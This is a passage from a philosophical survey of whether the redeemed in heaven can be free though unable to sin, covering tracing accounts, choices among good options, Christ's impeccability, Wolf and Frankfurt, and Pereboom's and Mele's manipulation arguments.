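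Hartman nevertheless argues that Jenny could have it. He first points out that virtues are always partly gifts. Families and communities teach people most of their moral beliefs, train their desires and give them others to admire. Children whom armed groups drug, terrorise and train as soldiers may have no real chance of becoming virtuous. If people can be free and responsible despite this dependence on others, Jenny may be too, even though her virtues are a gift.

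Hartman then argues that Jenny deserves some credit for accepting the gift. He assumes that God's grace made it possible for her to repent but left her free to refuse. Accepting was also difficult, as it is for an alcoholic to give in to her family's demand that she stop drinking. Jenny could foresee, at least in outline, that trusting God would change her character. He compares her to someone who becomes virtuous by freely taking a pill that she knows will have that effect.

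Hartman argues that the redeemed can have formed their own characters and still, as the New Testament says, have nothing to boast about. He gives the example of Jim, who has fallen onto a narrow ledge. Samantha lowers a rope and pulls him up. Jim held on to the rope, but it would be ungrateful of him to congratulate himself on that.

The comparison with the pill shows that Jenny can deserve *some* credit. But all her credit for an eternity of good behaviour then has to come from a single decision on her deathbed, and she must have been able to refuse to make it. If Augustine is right that God's grace makes people want what is good, Jenny did not have this choice. Hartman acknowledges that some theologians would deny it to her, and says that only the cooperative model could then make her free in heaven. She could then earn credit in purgatory even though she earned none by being converted.

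The other half of Hartman's comparison concerns how much freedom people have. Tammy has trusted God for most of a long life and, with his help, has worked hard at becoming good. If God perfected both women by himself, as on the unilateral model, Tammy would be responsible for much more of her character than Jenny, so Hartman says she would have more derivative freedom. On the cooperative model, both would have more of this freedom, and Jenny would gain more than Tammy. Hartman concludes that God has a reason to choose the cooperative model, and quotes Richard Swinburne's remark that if responsibility is good, "the more of it the better".

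That remark is open to doubt. A person who needed a thousand years in purgatory to become kind may be more responsible for her kindness than someone who became kind in a week, but she isn't obviously better off. Hartman concludes only that freedom gives God *a* reason to choose the cooperative model, and that other goods might outweigh that reason or lead God to treat different people differently.

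The cooperative model also has a drawback. People in purgatory can make the choices Hartman has in mind only if they can still choose wrongly, and he admits that some might then abandon God or never finish the process. He also notes that the sudden change of character in the unilateral model might replace Jenny with a different person, in which case Jenny herself would not get into heaven.

### Whether freedom can be derived from earlier choices

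All these proposals use tracing to explain the freedom of the redeemed. Matheson (2017), in *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, argues that it can explain only their responsibility. In one example, Sally freely gets very drunk, knowing that she might do something reckless, and then hits a child with her car. She is responsible, but Matheson thinks it makes little sense to say that she hit the child *freely*. We look back to her decision to drink because she had no control when she hit the child, and someone without control does not have free will.

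Pawl and Timpe can reply that the redeemed, unlike Sally, still have choices, because they can choose among good things. Matheson answers that Sally also had choices, though among bad things, since she could have driven even faster. She could not turn from a bad course to a good one, just as the redeemed cannot turn from a good course to a bad one.

Martin Luther may seem a better comparison for the redeemed than a drunk driver. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used Luther's declaration that he could do no other to argue that people can be responsible without alternatives. A defender of derivative freedom could add that Luther had formed the character that left him no alternative, and that he still seems to have acted freely. Matheson suspects that Luther seems free only because he could have done otherwise. Luther may have been saying how strongly he felt rather than what he was able to do,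 as a vegetarian often is when she says that she can't eat meat.

Matheson's reading is reasonable for Luther, but it is much less convincing for Pawl and Timpe's claim that they cannot will to torture a child for five cents. Most of us would take that claim literally. So Matheson has not shown that all such inabilities are figures of speech. Whether people act freely when they are literally unable to do otherwise is a separate question.

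Kittle agrees with Matheson's conclusion but thinks the case of Sally is not enough to establish it, because Sally lacks two kinds of control and the redeemed may lack only one. A person has what he calls choice-based control when it is up to her what to do, and implementation control when she successfully carries out an aim she already has. Suzy, by contrast, has become so kind that she runs to help a fallen old man without choosing to. She has no choice-based control over whether she helps, but she controls her movements very well. A defender of derivative freedom could say that Suzy acts freely because she is carrying out an aim that her own earlier choices gave her.

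In the first of his three replies, Kittle changes the story so that Sally falls asleep at the wheel and the car rolls on for thirty seconds before it hits the child. She is still responsible, but she does nothing that anyone could call derivatively free. Everyone therefore needs an explanation of derivative responsibility that does not mention derivative freedom, and that explanation will also cover Suzy.

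He then argues that implementation control is not a kind of freedom in itself. Robyn, for example, fears rabbits. She did nothing to cause this fear and has tried hard to lose it. When she sees a rabbit, she turns on the spot, judges the ground accurately and sprints away. Her control over her movements is perfect, but nobody would hold her responsible for running.

Finally, Kittle points out that responsibility lasts longer than control. If David lied to a friend in 2010, he is still responsible for the lie years later, but he is no longer controlling it. Suzy is likewise responsible now because of choices she made in the past, so it is misleading to say she is exercising the relevant control now. Kittle concludes that philosophers introduced derivative freedom only so they could say the redeemed freely refrain from sin, though he admits that his case is not conclusive.

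Hartman defends derivative freedom much as Pawl and Timpe do, by arguing that a person has a kind of control over an inevitable choice if she is responsible for the character that makes it inevitable. Kittle's example of David is a good answer, because all of that control might be in the past.

A sourcehood theorist can use a person's history differently, by saying that Suzy is free now because she acts on reasons that are truly her own, and that her earlier choices matter because they helped make those reasons hers. Robyn's fear was never truly her own. On this view Suzy's freedom does not need to derive from control she had in the past, so Kittle's objections to derivative freedom do not show that she is unfree. They do not settle the original disagreement about whether freedom requires a choice.

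### Whether people need to be able to change their minds

Matheson has another argument, which he thinks even defenders of derivative freedom must accept. He says the freedom to choose between good and evil is valuable because it lets people make up their own minds, and that this is valuable only if they can change their minds later. Someone whose character is fixed can no longer change her mind about good and evil, so by fixing her character she destroys the value of the freedom she used to fix it.

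He supports this with two comparisons from politics. A person who signed a contract to become someone's slave would be using her freedom to give it up, and we don't think people are free to do that. The right to vote would lose its value if voting for a party meant you could never vote against it. Matheson infers that if tracing accounts are correct, the redeemed have never had a valuable kind of freedom. If the characters of the damned are also fixed, they haven't had one either. Then nobody has, and the free will defence fails because it depends on the value of this freedom.

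Kittle thinks this is badly mistaken. A slave contract that came up for renewal every year would let people change their minds, but it would still be terrible. People who can elect a government for life are worse off than people who hold regular elections but better off than people who never vote, so their one vote is worth something. Many valuable choices are irreversible. Someone who gives a kidney to a relative cannot take it back, and we would think less of the gift if she had reserved the right to. Kittle also imagines opening an office window to let out a swarm of wasps. Being unable to let them back in doesn't make that choice less valuable.

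He suggests that being able to change our minds is often useful because it protects us from harm. A government may turn out to be incompetent or corrupt, so voters need a way to remove it. Nothing like this can happen in heaven, where nobody will discover that she was wrong to love God.

The kidney and wasp examples show that Matheson's general claim is false, but neither choice changes what the person will be able to want afterwards. Fixing one's character does, which makes Matheson's worry more reasonable than the wasp example suggests. A twenty-year-old who could take a pill that made her values permanent would be wise to refuse it, even if her values were good, because she may not understand them very well yet.

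But people usually form their characters through many decisions. Teresa became honest over many years, and until the last of her choices she could have changed her mind. By then she knew well what honesty was like and what she had to give up for it. If God perfects Jenny as soon as she dies, this answer works much less well for her than for Teresa and Tammy, because she made only one decision and had very little time to reconsider it.

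Like Donnelly, Matheson concludes that the redeemed can sin and that God would expel them if they did, as he expelled Lucifer. He thinks Timpe cannot rule this out, because Timpe admits that Lucifer's sin is partly arbitrary and that nobody can fully explain it. If we had no idea how babies grow teeth, Matheson says, we could not rule out old people growing new ones.

Kittle objects that a choice can be partly arbitrary without being a complete mystery. Anselm's devil, for example, had no further reason for giving up uprightness, but his separate desire for happiness explains how he could give it up. If the redeemed see no reason at all to sin, they have no such choice to make. Hartman adds that the Bible promises a *new* heaven and earth, so the place where Lucifer sinned is not the final home of the redeemed.

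### A time when the person could have done wrong

Pawl and Timpe say that if anyone other than God is free and has a character that rules out sin, there must have been an earlier time when she was free and her character did not rule it out. God could give any of us a perfect character right now, but if he did so by himself, we would not be free. They don't regard this as a limit on his power, because they think it is contradictory for a person to be free in this sense and have a character that comes entirely from God.

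Some Christians may suspect this is Pelagianism, the view that people can earn their way to heaven without special help from God. Pawl and Timpe deny it, saying only that a person's free cooperation must play some part in forming her character, and that God's saving grace can still be an entirely free gift at the start. Augustine would probably not have been satisfied, since he thought God's grace also produces the person's own efforts.

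Pawl and Timpe use the requirement to answer Michael Martin, who asked why God did not create a world that was heavenly from the beginning. They imagine God creating a copy of heaven as it will be after the Last Judgement, with no history before it. The people in the copy would have the same characters as the redeemed, but they would not be free, because their own actions had not formed those characters. Strictly speaking, Pawl and Timpe should say only that these people would not *freely refrain from sin*, since they could still choose between singing and playing the harp.

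Having once been able to sin is not enough, because Pawl and Timpe also require that a person freely formed the character that now rules out sin. Suppose Teresa had been free to steal until she was fifty and had often done so, and God had then replaced her character overnight without asking her. She would fail this condition because her new honesty would not have come from her choices. The account therefore needs a period in which she could have done wrong and her choices helped make her unable to do it. If Kittle is right about the epistemic condition, she must also have been able to see roughly where those choices were leading. Infants who die soon after baptism have no such period on earth, so on this account they would need one after death before they could deserve any credit for never sinning.

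Because Pawl and Timpe require a history, they count only the Teresa who formed her own character as freely refusing to rob the poor. This is strange, because the Teresa in the copy of heaven would feel the same concern for the poor and refuse for the same reasons. If the second Teresa also had false memories of becoming honest, neither woman could tell which of them she was.

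## Choosing only among good options

Neither Teresa can rob the poor, but both can still choose how to help them. Pawl and Timpe think the redeemed make many such choices, and make them freely in the ordinary libertarian sense, since more than one option is open to them at the time. But this freedom may not be worth much. Plantinga defines significant freedom as requiring that one of the options be wrong, so the redeemed don't have it. Pawl and Timpe call this the most serious objection to their account.

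### Good and better

Pawl and Timpe agree that the redeemed lack significant freedom but deny that this is a loss. They see no reason why the redeemed should need a freedom that God lacks. They also think Plantinga's definition leaves out choices that plainly carry moral weight, such as a donor's choice between Oxfam and a local shelter, or the choice of a devil who has become too vicious to do anything good between torturing Teresa himself and sending his demons to do it.

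Pawl and Timpe therefore define a *morally relevant choice* as a free choice among at least two options, one of which is better than another. None of the options has to be wrong. Their main examples are supererogatory acts, good acts that go beyond duty. A neighbour who drives you to the airport at four in the morning does more for you than one who offers to book a taxi, but the second has done nothing wrong. In heaven, a woman might pray for all her descendants, for all her godchildren or for one particular friend, and Pawl and Timpe say her character need not determine which she chooses.

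Their examples don't all fit the definition equally well. If the gift to Oxfam would be exactly as good as the gift to the shelter, the choice between them is not morally relevant. The choice of whom to pray for is likewise morally relevant only if some of these prayers are better than others.

Pawl and Timpe give two reasons why morally relevant choices matter. When someone does more than her duty, we can think better of her, and her character improves. Thomas Flint pointed out to them that neither reason seems to apply in heaven. The redeemed already have perfect characters, so choosing the better of two good acts can't make them better people or show that they are better than we thought.

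Pawl and Timpe answer that a person can be perfect in one sense and still improve in another. On the traditional account of the virtues, temperance is a mean between gluttony and insensibility to pleasure. Someone exactly on the mean can't get any closer to it, but he can hold to it more firmly. A man who stopped drinking last week and a man who stopped twenty years ago may both be sober, but a bad day could lead the first to drink again. Pawl and Timpe suggest that this firmness may have no upper limit. If so, Andrew could hold to the mean so firmly that he can't leave it, and still come to hold to it more firmly.

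The example of the two drinkers measures firmness by how much temptation each could withstand. This measure doesn't work for Andrew, because no temptation could move him even on his first day in heaven. But a virtue can grow in other ways. A mother who could never abandon her son may love him more deeply when he is ten than she did when he was born. If Andrew's virtues can deepen like this, he can improve without ever having been at risk of sinning.

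### Whether a perfect person could choose the lesser good

Pawl and Timpe also suggested that if we think of the redeemed as holding on to the good, and not just to the mean, they can come closer to God forever. Cowan (2011) uses this suggestion against them in *Compatibilism and the Sinlessness of the Redeemed in Heaven*, arguing that everyone in heaven wants to be as close to God as possible. If supererogatory acts bring people closer to him, nobody there could choose not to do them. Seeking to be closer to God may even be a duty, in which case these acts aren't supererogatory. Either way, the redeemed don't have a libertarian choice about whether to do them.

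Cowan allows that the redeemed might still choose between equally good acts, but he thinks these choices have no moral importance. He adapts a remark by Edward Wierenga to say that the redeemed would be free only "when it doesn't matter what they do".

One of the journal's referees suggested a harder case, in which a redeemed woman has thought of a good act and must decide whether to do it or try to think of a better one. Even if she wants to honour God as much as she can, she may not know what she should do. Cowan replies that if she has good reason to expect a better idea, she can't refrain from looking for it. If she doesn't know which option is better, she is choosing between acts that are equal as far as she can tell, and she is no better a person for happening to pick the better one.

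In *Heavenly Freedom*, Pawl and Timpe (2013) answer that growing ever closer to God was never part of their theory. They included the image because they thought it was "nice", and they are willing to drop it. They argue that if supererogatory acts don't bring the redeemed closer to God, Cowan has not shown why the redeemed would be unable to resist doing them. They add that the redeemed would be free even without morally relevant choices. In *God, Heavenly Freedom, and Evil*, Cowan maintains that his criticisms still stand.

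Without the image, a perfectly good person has one less motive for always choosing the better act, but she would presumably have others. If praying for all her descendants would help more people than praying for one friend, she has a reason to pray for them all, whether or not doing so brings her closer to God. On earth, we don't expect people to do all the good they could, mainly because that would demand too much of them. The neighbour who books a taxi, for example, needs his sleep. The redeemed don't get tired and have no urgent business, so it is harder to see why one of them would choose to do less.

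Pawl and Timpe could reply that sometimes there is no best option. Suppose that however long the woman prays for her descendants, praying a little longer would be better. She has to stop at some point to do anything else, and her character can't make her choose the best length because there isn't one. She would then be choosing among options that differ in value. This reply applies only to goods that can increase without limit, but a person who lives forever might have many of them.

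### Brown's amendment

Brown (2015), in *Making the Best Even Better*, wants to keep most of Pawl and Timpe's account but thinks it conflicts with Catholic teaching. One problem is that, according to the fifteenth-century Council of Florence, baptised infants who die go straight to heaven, so they have no time, even in purgatory, to form their own characters. Brown also describes a Catholic view on which nobody's character improves in purgatory, and people there only suffer the removal of whatever keeps them from loving God as fully as they will in heaven.

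Brown's other main objection is that the redeemed can't grow closer to God. He imagines two women who reach heaven: Sarah, a nun who spent her life serving the poor, and Samantha, who held back because she told herself she would have plenty of time in eternity to grow closer to God. If people can make progress in heaven, Samantha might eventually overtake Sarah, and Brown thinks this would make their choices on earth matter too little. He also cites Aquinas, who held that merit and progress belong to this life and that the vision of God is timeless and unchanging. Brown recognises that these arguments will mainly persuade people who accept that tradition. But if he is right, the redeemed have no morally relevant choices, provided that such choices would bring them closer to God.

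Brown therefore looks for choices that have moral weight even when no option is better than another. In one example, Jane is a virtuous woman who will certainly give some of her spare income to people in need. She can give it to the sick, to the poor or partly to each, and she correctly judges these options equally good. She feels particularly called to help the sick, so she gives it to them. Brown says this choice has moral weight because it expresses her good character. He calls a choice *morally grave* if it is virtuous or vicious and it forms, causes or expresses the character of the person who makes it.

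By this definition, all the free choices of the redeemed are morally grave, because each expresses a perfect character. Aquinas thought that the redeemed also do ordinary things that take time, such as moving their bodies from place to place. Brown's example is a saint who decides to travel to Mars. Even those who died as infants can make such choices, although they never chose between good and evil.

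The difficulty is that Jane shows her generosity by giving her money away, and her character guarantees that she will do this. She chooses to give it to the sick, but she would have been just as generous if she had given it to the poor. So her choice expresses her character, but the part that deserves moral credit, giving the money away, is not the part she chose.

Her calling to help the sick may still be important because it is part of what makes her Jane and not some other generous person. A world in which every virtuous person did the same thing would lack something, even if it contained no less virtue. This is a reason to value Jane's freedom, but not to praise her more than someone who helps the poor.

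Brown also has to explain why God gives people the freedom to do wrong if infants can reach heaven without it. He answers that each person must enter a friendship freely, unlike the relation between a father and son. Someone who died in infancy would, he thinks, be perfectly happy in heaven, with every desire satisfied, but less happy than someone who had chosen God's friendship on earth.

### The lack-of-value problem

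Kittle's "lack-of-value problem" is the worry that choices among only good options are not valuable enough. It is especially pressing for believers who rely on the free will defence, because they must explain how heaven can be better than earth without the freedom to choose between good and evil.

The problem is less urgent for Pawl and Timpe than for Kittle. As Kittle points out, they treat choices among good options as an extra, because they think derivative freedom is enough to make the redeemed free. Kittle rejects derivative freedom, so he has to show that these choices give the redeemed a freedom worth having.

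Kittle starts by observing that being morally perfect doesn't mean being perfect in every way. The philosopher W. S. Anglin suggested that the redeemed might forget things. A mathematician who had forgotten her proof of a theorem could enjoy working it out again, and Anglin thought this might let her experience a kind of beauty that belongs to God. Kittle adds that she might even choose to forget the proof so that she could rediscover it. Richard Swinburne pointed out that the redeemed will have knowledge and abilities they lacked on earth, so they will have more to choose from. They won't choose whether to worship God, but they might choose how. The mathematician could worship by proving the theorem or by helping someone else see why it is beautiful.

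These examples show that the redeemed could have plenty of worthwhile things to do, but not that it would be good for them to choose which to do. The mathematician might enjoy her proof just as much if God had picked the theorem. Important choices on earth, such as Kittle's example of emigration, are better evidence. A couple deciding whether to move to Canada may have two good options, neither better than the other. But the decision will affect what work they do and who their friends are, and most people would hate to have someone else make it for them. Such choices are a good answer to Cowan's remark that the redeemed would be free only when it doesn't matter what they do. Which of two good things someone does can matter a great deal to her life, even if it makes no difference to how good a person she is.

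Kittle doesn't claim to have a complete account of what makes a choice worth having. Hoque tries to give a fuller one in *The realm of enhanced agency* (*AGATHEOS – European Journal for Philosophy of Religion*, June 2025). Hoque thinks philosophers have struggled to see the point of choices in heaven because they assume that God created people mainly to be united with them. Once the redeemed are united with God, their choices seem to have nothing left to achieve. Hoque proposes instead that God creates to bring about as much good as possible. Heaven would then be a "realm of enhanced agency", where people with bodies and good wills have the widest possible scope for action and use it to add to the goodness of creation and come closer to God.

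Hoque also argues that choosing helps people grow. He borrows from the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that when a person is torn between two things she strongly wants, processes in her brain compete. Kane thinks new capacities can emerge when she settles the conflict by choosing. A redeemed woman might be torn this way between composing music and teaching. Hoque thinks trivial choices would probably not have this effect, so heaven must offer a very wide range of goods. He concludes that choices among them could be supremely valuable.

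This gives the redeemed much more to do than sing and play the harp, and it explains why it might be good for them to make their own decisions. The claim about brains is speculative, and Hoque presents it as an intuition. His view of God's purpose also brings back Cowan's objection. If the point of heaven is to produce as much good as possible, its inhabitants should always do whatever produces the most. Hoque admits that people determined by earlier causes to choose the best option would produce more good than people free to choose a lesser one. He rejects such determinism mainly because he thinks it would make evil on earth too hard to explain. He has to rely on the value of choosing, and of the growth it brings, to explain why the redeemed should be free to choose the lesser good.

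### An honest doctor

Suppose Ruth is a doctor who is unable to lie. On Thursday evening she learns that Tom's cancer has returned. He is about to drive home alone, but his daughter can come with him on Friday, and waiting a night would not affect his treatment. Ruth can tell him now or ask them both to come in the next day. When she tells him, she can spend ten minutes explaining the result, which is all her job requires, or stay for an hour after her shift to talk about what he is afraid of.

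Even though she can't lie, Ruth could still do wrong. She could be brutal, or avoid Tom for weeks so that he never gets to ask. To make her more like the redeemed, suppose her character rules out these things too.

When Tom asks whether the cancer is back, Ruth says that it is. He has good reason to trust her and admire her honesty, but choosing when and how to tell him earns her no credit for not lying. If she deserves that credit, it is because she made herself honest or because she tells the truth for reasons that are her own. She also gets no credit for overcoming temptation, though a colleague who longed to tell Tom that everything was fine and made himself tell the truth would deserve some.

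If Thursday and Friday are equally good, Ruth is responsible for choosing Friday, and Tom can thank her for thinking of his daughter. But her choice doesn't make her better than a doctor who tells him on Thursday so that he won't lie awake wondering.

Staying the extra hour is different. If Ruth could have gone home without doing anything wrong, knew that it would be better to stay, and stayed, she deserves credit for her generosity. She would deserve just as much credit if she had been born unable to lie, because she earns it by what she chooses that evening.

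But this is true only if she could have left. If her generosity is as perfect as her honesty, she couldn't have gone home, just as she couldn't have lied, and praising her for staying needs the same defence as praising her for telling the truth. Anyone who praises the redeemed for choosing the better of two good acts must hold that a perfectly good person could have chosen the lesser one.

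## Made good by another: compatibilism, praise and manipulation

Suppose God made Ruth, the honest doctor, unable to lie. She still tells Tom the truth because she thinks he is entitled to it. A defender of her honesty can't point to earlier choices that made her honest, but he can say that it doesn't matter where her character came from, because we praise people for what they are like. Jonathan Edwards took this position in *Freedom of the Will* (1754) and defended it by asking his opponents what they thought about God.

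### Edwards on the praise of God

Edwards's opponents were Arminians, Protestants who held, against Calvinists like him, that people are free to accept or refuse God's grace. In *God's moral Excellency necessary, yet virtuous and praiseworthy*, a section of Part III, Edwards responds to the English theologian Daniel Whitby. Whitby had written that if all human actions are necessary, virtue and vice are "empty names", because nobody deserves praise for what he could not avoid. But Whitby also admitted that God is necessarily good. Edwards says that, by Whitby's reasoning, God's goodness deserves no more praise than the brightness of the sun, and we owe him no thanks for it.

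The Arminians could hardly reply that God might have been bad. They often argued that Calvinist doctrines are inconsistent with God's goodness and so must be false. That argument assumes that God cannot be anything but good.

Edwards then asks what the Arminians mean by praise. If it expresses esteem, love, admiration, honour or gratitude, the Bible directs all of these to God more than to anyone else. If they mean some further kind of respect, which a virtuous man deserves and God does not, they should say what it is. Edwards doesn't think it can be reward. Nobody can reward God, but only because he is already perfectly happy, and people who want to repay his kindness can help the poor.

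A libertarian could answer that the further thing is the credit people earn by resisting temptation, like the credit Keller gives a man who is provoked to kill but holds back. She needn't think this makes him better than God. But Edwards shows that much of our praise doesn't depend on whether a person could have done wrong.

His argument is less helpful to Ruth, because nobody made God good. In *Agency Incompatibilism and Divine Agency*, Steward (2015), an incompatibilist, considers a similar argument from God's goodness to compatibilism and replies that a crucial premise is ambiguous. A libertarian can also accept that God is praiseworthy because his goodness has no outside cause, but deny that anything follows about a creature whose goodness has one. Edwards needed an example of such a creature, and he thought Christ's human soul was one.

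### Christ's inability to sin

The Council of Chalcedon taught in 451 that Christ is one person with a divine nature and a complete human nature. A later council at Constantinople added that he has a human will, which never opposes his divine will. Most theologians have held that Christ could not sin even as a man. *Freedom And Impeccability* gives three reasons: he is a divine person, he enjoyed the beatific vision while on earth, and he had grace that he could not lose.

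Edwards offers eleven arguments of his own in *The Acts of the Will of the human soul of Jesus Christ*, most of which appeal to promises. God had promised through the prophets that the Messiah would succeed, and God cannot break a promise. He had already saved Abraham and others because of what Christ was going to do. Christ himself promised his disciples places in his kingdom, which would have been presumptuous if he might still have failed.

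These arguments show that Christ was certain not to sin, but a promise doesn't explain what makes an action impossible. A father who promises that his son will be home by ten may know that the boy is always punctual, or may intend to fetch him. Edwards's first argument is more informative because it rests on God's promise to uphold Christ by his Spirit under every temptation. If God upheld him in this way, Christ's human will remained holy because God kept it holy.

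Edwards then points out that Christ met every condition Whitby had set for being a moral agent. He received commands and obeyed them, and he hoped for a reward, since the Letter to the Hebrews says he endured the cross "for the joy that was set before him". He underwent trials, and God exalted him for his obedience. If necessity cancelled virtue, Christ would deserve no more praise than "a clock or mere machine". Christians who agree that Christ could not sin and that he deserves praise will find this argument hard to resist. Simon Episcopius, a leading Arminian, avoided it by denying that Christ was unable to sin.

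Swinburne (2025), in *The Free Will of a Sinless Incarnate God*, tries to accept both claims without becoming a compatibilist. He objects to the view that Christ could have sinned but never did, because God would then have risked everyone's salvation, much as a drunk driver risks other people's lives. He also gives up his 1994 proposal that Christ could not do wrong but was free to do no more than his duty. Christ had no duty to die for anyone, so under that proposal he might have decided not to, and the incarnation would have failed in its main purpose.

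Swinburne now holds that God determined in advance that Christ would do no wrong, but that Christ still felt what other people feel when tempted. Similarly, someone who has promised to eat only vegan food during Lent, and has made it impossible for himself to eat anything else, can still long for cheese. In *Resisting Desire*, Hill (2025) uses "internalist" for views like this, on which Christ himself felt some desire to do less than the best. Hill thinks all internalist views face serious problems that do not arise if Christ had no such desire.

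Swinburne explains how Christ's free will could resemble ours using the idea of a "serious choice", a choice between right and wrong in which doing right takes effort. Suppose a stranger drops some money. One person returns it without a thought, another pockets it without a thought, and a third struggles with himself. Only the third faces a serious choice, and even he probably wouldn't struggle over whether to commit murder for the same amount. People therefore differ in which choices are serious for them. Swinburne suggests that Christ had the power to make serious choices but that God arranged for him never to face one. An athlete who only ever enters sprints can likewise have the power to run a mile in four minutes.

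A power that Christ never used can't explain why he deserves praise, so Swinburne traces that praise to an earlier free choice. A terrorist who lays a mine is guilty of killing the driver who sets it off hours later. Similarly, before God created the world, he freely chose to become a man in a place where people would crucify him for living and teaching as he did. He had equally good options, such as forgiving repentant people without making any sacrifice for them. Christ deserves praise for his death because he is the person who made that choice.

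This is a reasonable explanation of why Christ deserves praise, but it applies only to him, because he arranged his own inability to sin. If God made Ruth unable to lie, she can't take credit for God's decision.

Sijuwade (2025), in *The Free Will of a Sinless Incarnate God and the Dispositional Incarnation*, objects that a choice made before Christ was human can't give him human freedom. He relies on Robert Kane, the libertarian whose account of inner conflict Hoque applies to heaven. Kane holds that free people must sometimes have had more than one option open to them, given the same past and the same laws of nature. They must also be at least partly responsible for whatever now determines what they do. People meet these conditions through "self-forming actions". For example, a woman torn between her duty and her interests makes a choice that nothing has determined, and that choice helps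 form her character. Her later actions can simply express that character.

If God determined that Christ would never sin, then Christ's moral choices expressed his character but did not help form it. Swinburne might say that Christ formed his character by choosing among good things, but Sijuwade answers that temptations to do wrong usually shape people's characters most. He concludes that Swinburne must either deny that Christ was fully human or say that being human doesn't require the freedom to form one's character through moral choices. He thinks the second option would mean abandoning the traditional Christian view of responsibility.

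Swinburne can fairly reply that an infant who dies has never performed a self-forming action, and nobody doubts that she was human. Sijuwade may say that only the capacity for such actions matters, but Swinburne can answer that Christ had the capacity and never had occasion to use it. The objection is stronger as a point about credit, because if nothing Christ did as a man helped to make him good, his human life added nothing to the credit he had already earned as God.

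Sijuwade prefers to say that Christ could have sinned as a man but would not have, because his divine nature gave him a deep inclination to the good. He compares Christ to St Francis, who was free to embezzle money from the poor but had become a man who never would. On this view, Christ is sinless but not impeccable. Swinburne's worry about risk also applies, because an inclination that doesn't determine what someone does seems to leave some chance, however small, that he will act against it.

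Loke (2023), in *The Impeccability of Christ, Divine Omnipotence, and Moral Perfection*, argues instead that God incarnate had libertarian freedom but no desire for evil, and so could not choose it. Johnson (2026), in *The Scylla and Charybdis of Libertarian Christology*, quotes Loke as reasoning that Christ did not need alternatives because he is himself the ground of morality and the first cause of his choices. Again, no ordinary creature could claim this.

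Johnson thinks that libertarians cannot explain how Christ is one person. If Christ's divine will does not determine his human will, Johnson argues, then either the human will could oppose the divine will or its choices come from some other source, and there would be two agents. He compares this to a man playing a video game whose character starts doing things the man never chose. The man would say, "That wasn't me." Johnson concludes that the divine will determines everything Christ says and does as a man, and that Christ is still free.

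One might object that if being determined by God's will made Christ and God one person, everyone God determines would be God too. Johnson replies that a man chopping wood moves both his arm and his axe, but only the arm is part of him. If God determines everything, Christ's human nature is like the arm and other people are like the axe. This explains what is special about Christ, but it makes praising other people harder to justify, since nobody praises an axe for chopping well. Johnson could say that people, unlike axes, understand and care about what they are doing. That is a good answer, but it doesn't depend on anything about Christ, and secular philosophers have developed it in more detail.

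### Wolf and Frankfurt

Wolf (1980) argues in *Asymmetrical freedom* that praise and blame have different requirements. If someone does the right thing for the right reasons, she is free and responsible even if earlier causes determined her to do it. If she does something wrong, she is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. This fits much of what people ordinarily say. For example, they use "he couldn't hurt a fly" as a compliment and "he couldn't help hitting her" as an excuse.

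Wolf's reason for the asymmetry is that responsibility requires the ability to recognise good reasons and act on them. A shop assistant who returns a lost purse because its owner will need it is using this ability, so she must have it. One who keeps the purse might lack it, so we have to ask whether he could have acted better. According to *Freedom and Reason*, a paper on her work, Wolf asks why anyone would want to be able to act for reasons other than goodness and truth. She also denies that free people must be the ultimate source of what they do, so she can praise Ruth for her honesty even if God gave it to her.

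*Alternative possibilities and asymmetry* (Mayr 2019) defends a narrower version of the asymmetry. Some moral norms give us reasons to weigh, but others forbid us to treat certain actions as options. A nurse alone with a rich, unconscious patient doesn't weigh the value of his watch against the wrongness of theft. If she could not have stolen it, that may show how well she has understood the norm.

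On the other side, *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* defends the claim that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she was able, on some occasion, to act otherwise. One of its premises is that "You ought to do X" is the right answer to someone deciding what to do only if she is able to do X. This premise is very plausible, and it gives us a reason to think that anyone we blame must have been able to do the right thing. How it applies to praise is less clear. A woman who did what she ought was able to do it, but to show that she must also have been able to do wrong, we would need the further principle that nobody ought to do something unless she is able not to do it. Wolf has no reason to accept this principle.

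The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "volitional necessity" for being unable to do something because of what one cares about. In one of his examples, a mother decides that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes, she finds that she cannot do it. An addict who hates his addiction may also be unable to do what he has decided to do, but his craving feels to him like an outside force, and the mother's love doesn't feel that way to her. She may not want to be someone who could give up her child. Frankfurt thought that such a person remains free, since only her own will constrains her.

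Frankfurt's mother acts against her own judgement of what is best, whereas the people Wolf praises act on good reasons. A loyal gangster could also find it unthinkable to betray his boss. Frankfurt can say that the gangster's loyalty is fully his own, but Wolf wouldn't praise him for it.

Neither of them requires people to have formed their own character. Frankfurt said so explicitly in 2002, in a reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer. He wrote that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for what they then do because of it. Everyone's character comes from circumstances beyond their control, and Frankfurt didn't think it mattered whether someone had arranged those circumstances on purpose.

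### Professor Plum and Ernie

Many philosophers think it does matter and have used examples of manipulation to argue against compatibilism. The best known are Derk Pereboom's four cases, which he set out in *Living without Free Will* (2001) and later revised. In each case Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. He endorses the desire he acts on and could have resisted it. His selfishness is in character, and he would have changed his mind if he had seen strong enough reasons to.

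- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts thinking about what to do. This makes him reason selfishly, and his decision inevitably follows.
- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and his decision inevitably follows from this and his circumstances.
- Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
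- Nobody has interfered with Plum, but the past and the laws of nature determine that he reasons selfishly and kills White.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is important enough to make Plum responsible. If Pereboom is right, Plum isn't responsible even when nobody has interfered with him. Pereboom thinks this is because factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case.

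Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), needs only one manipulator. Diana is a goddess in a universe where determinism is true. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time, and she knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world. She works out that if she puts together a particular zygote in a woman named Mary, it will grow into a man who will bring the event about. The man, Ernie, grows up to be rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a certain action is best, and does it, just as Diana planned. The argument has three steps:

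1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie isn't free or responsible for anything he does.
2. There is no important difference, as far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, between Ernie's zygote and any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Mele does not endorse this conclusion, since he is undecided about compatibilism. The argument is simpler than Pereboom's because Diana never interferes with Ernie after he is conceived.

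### A designer who plants good values

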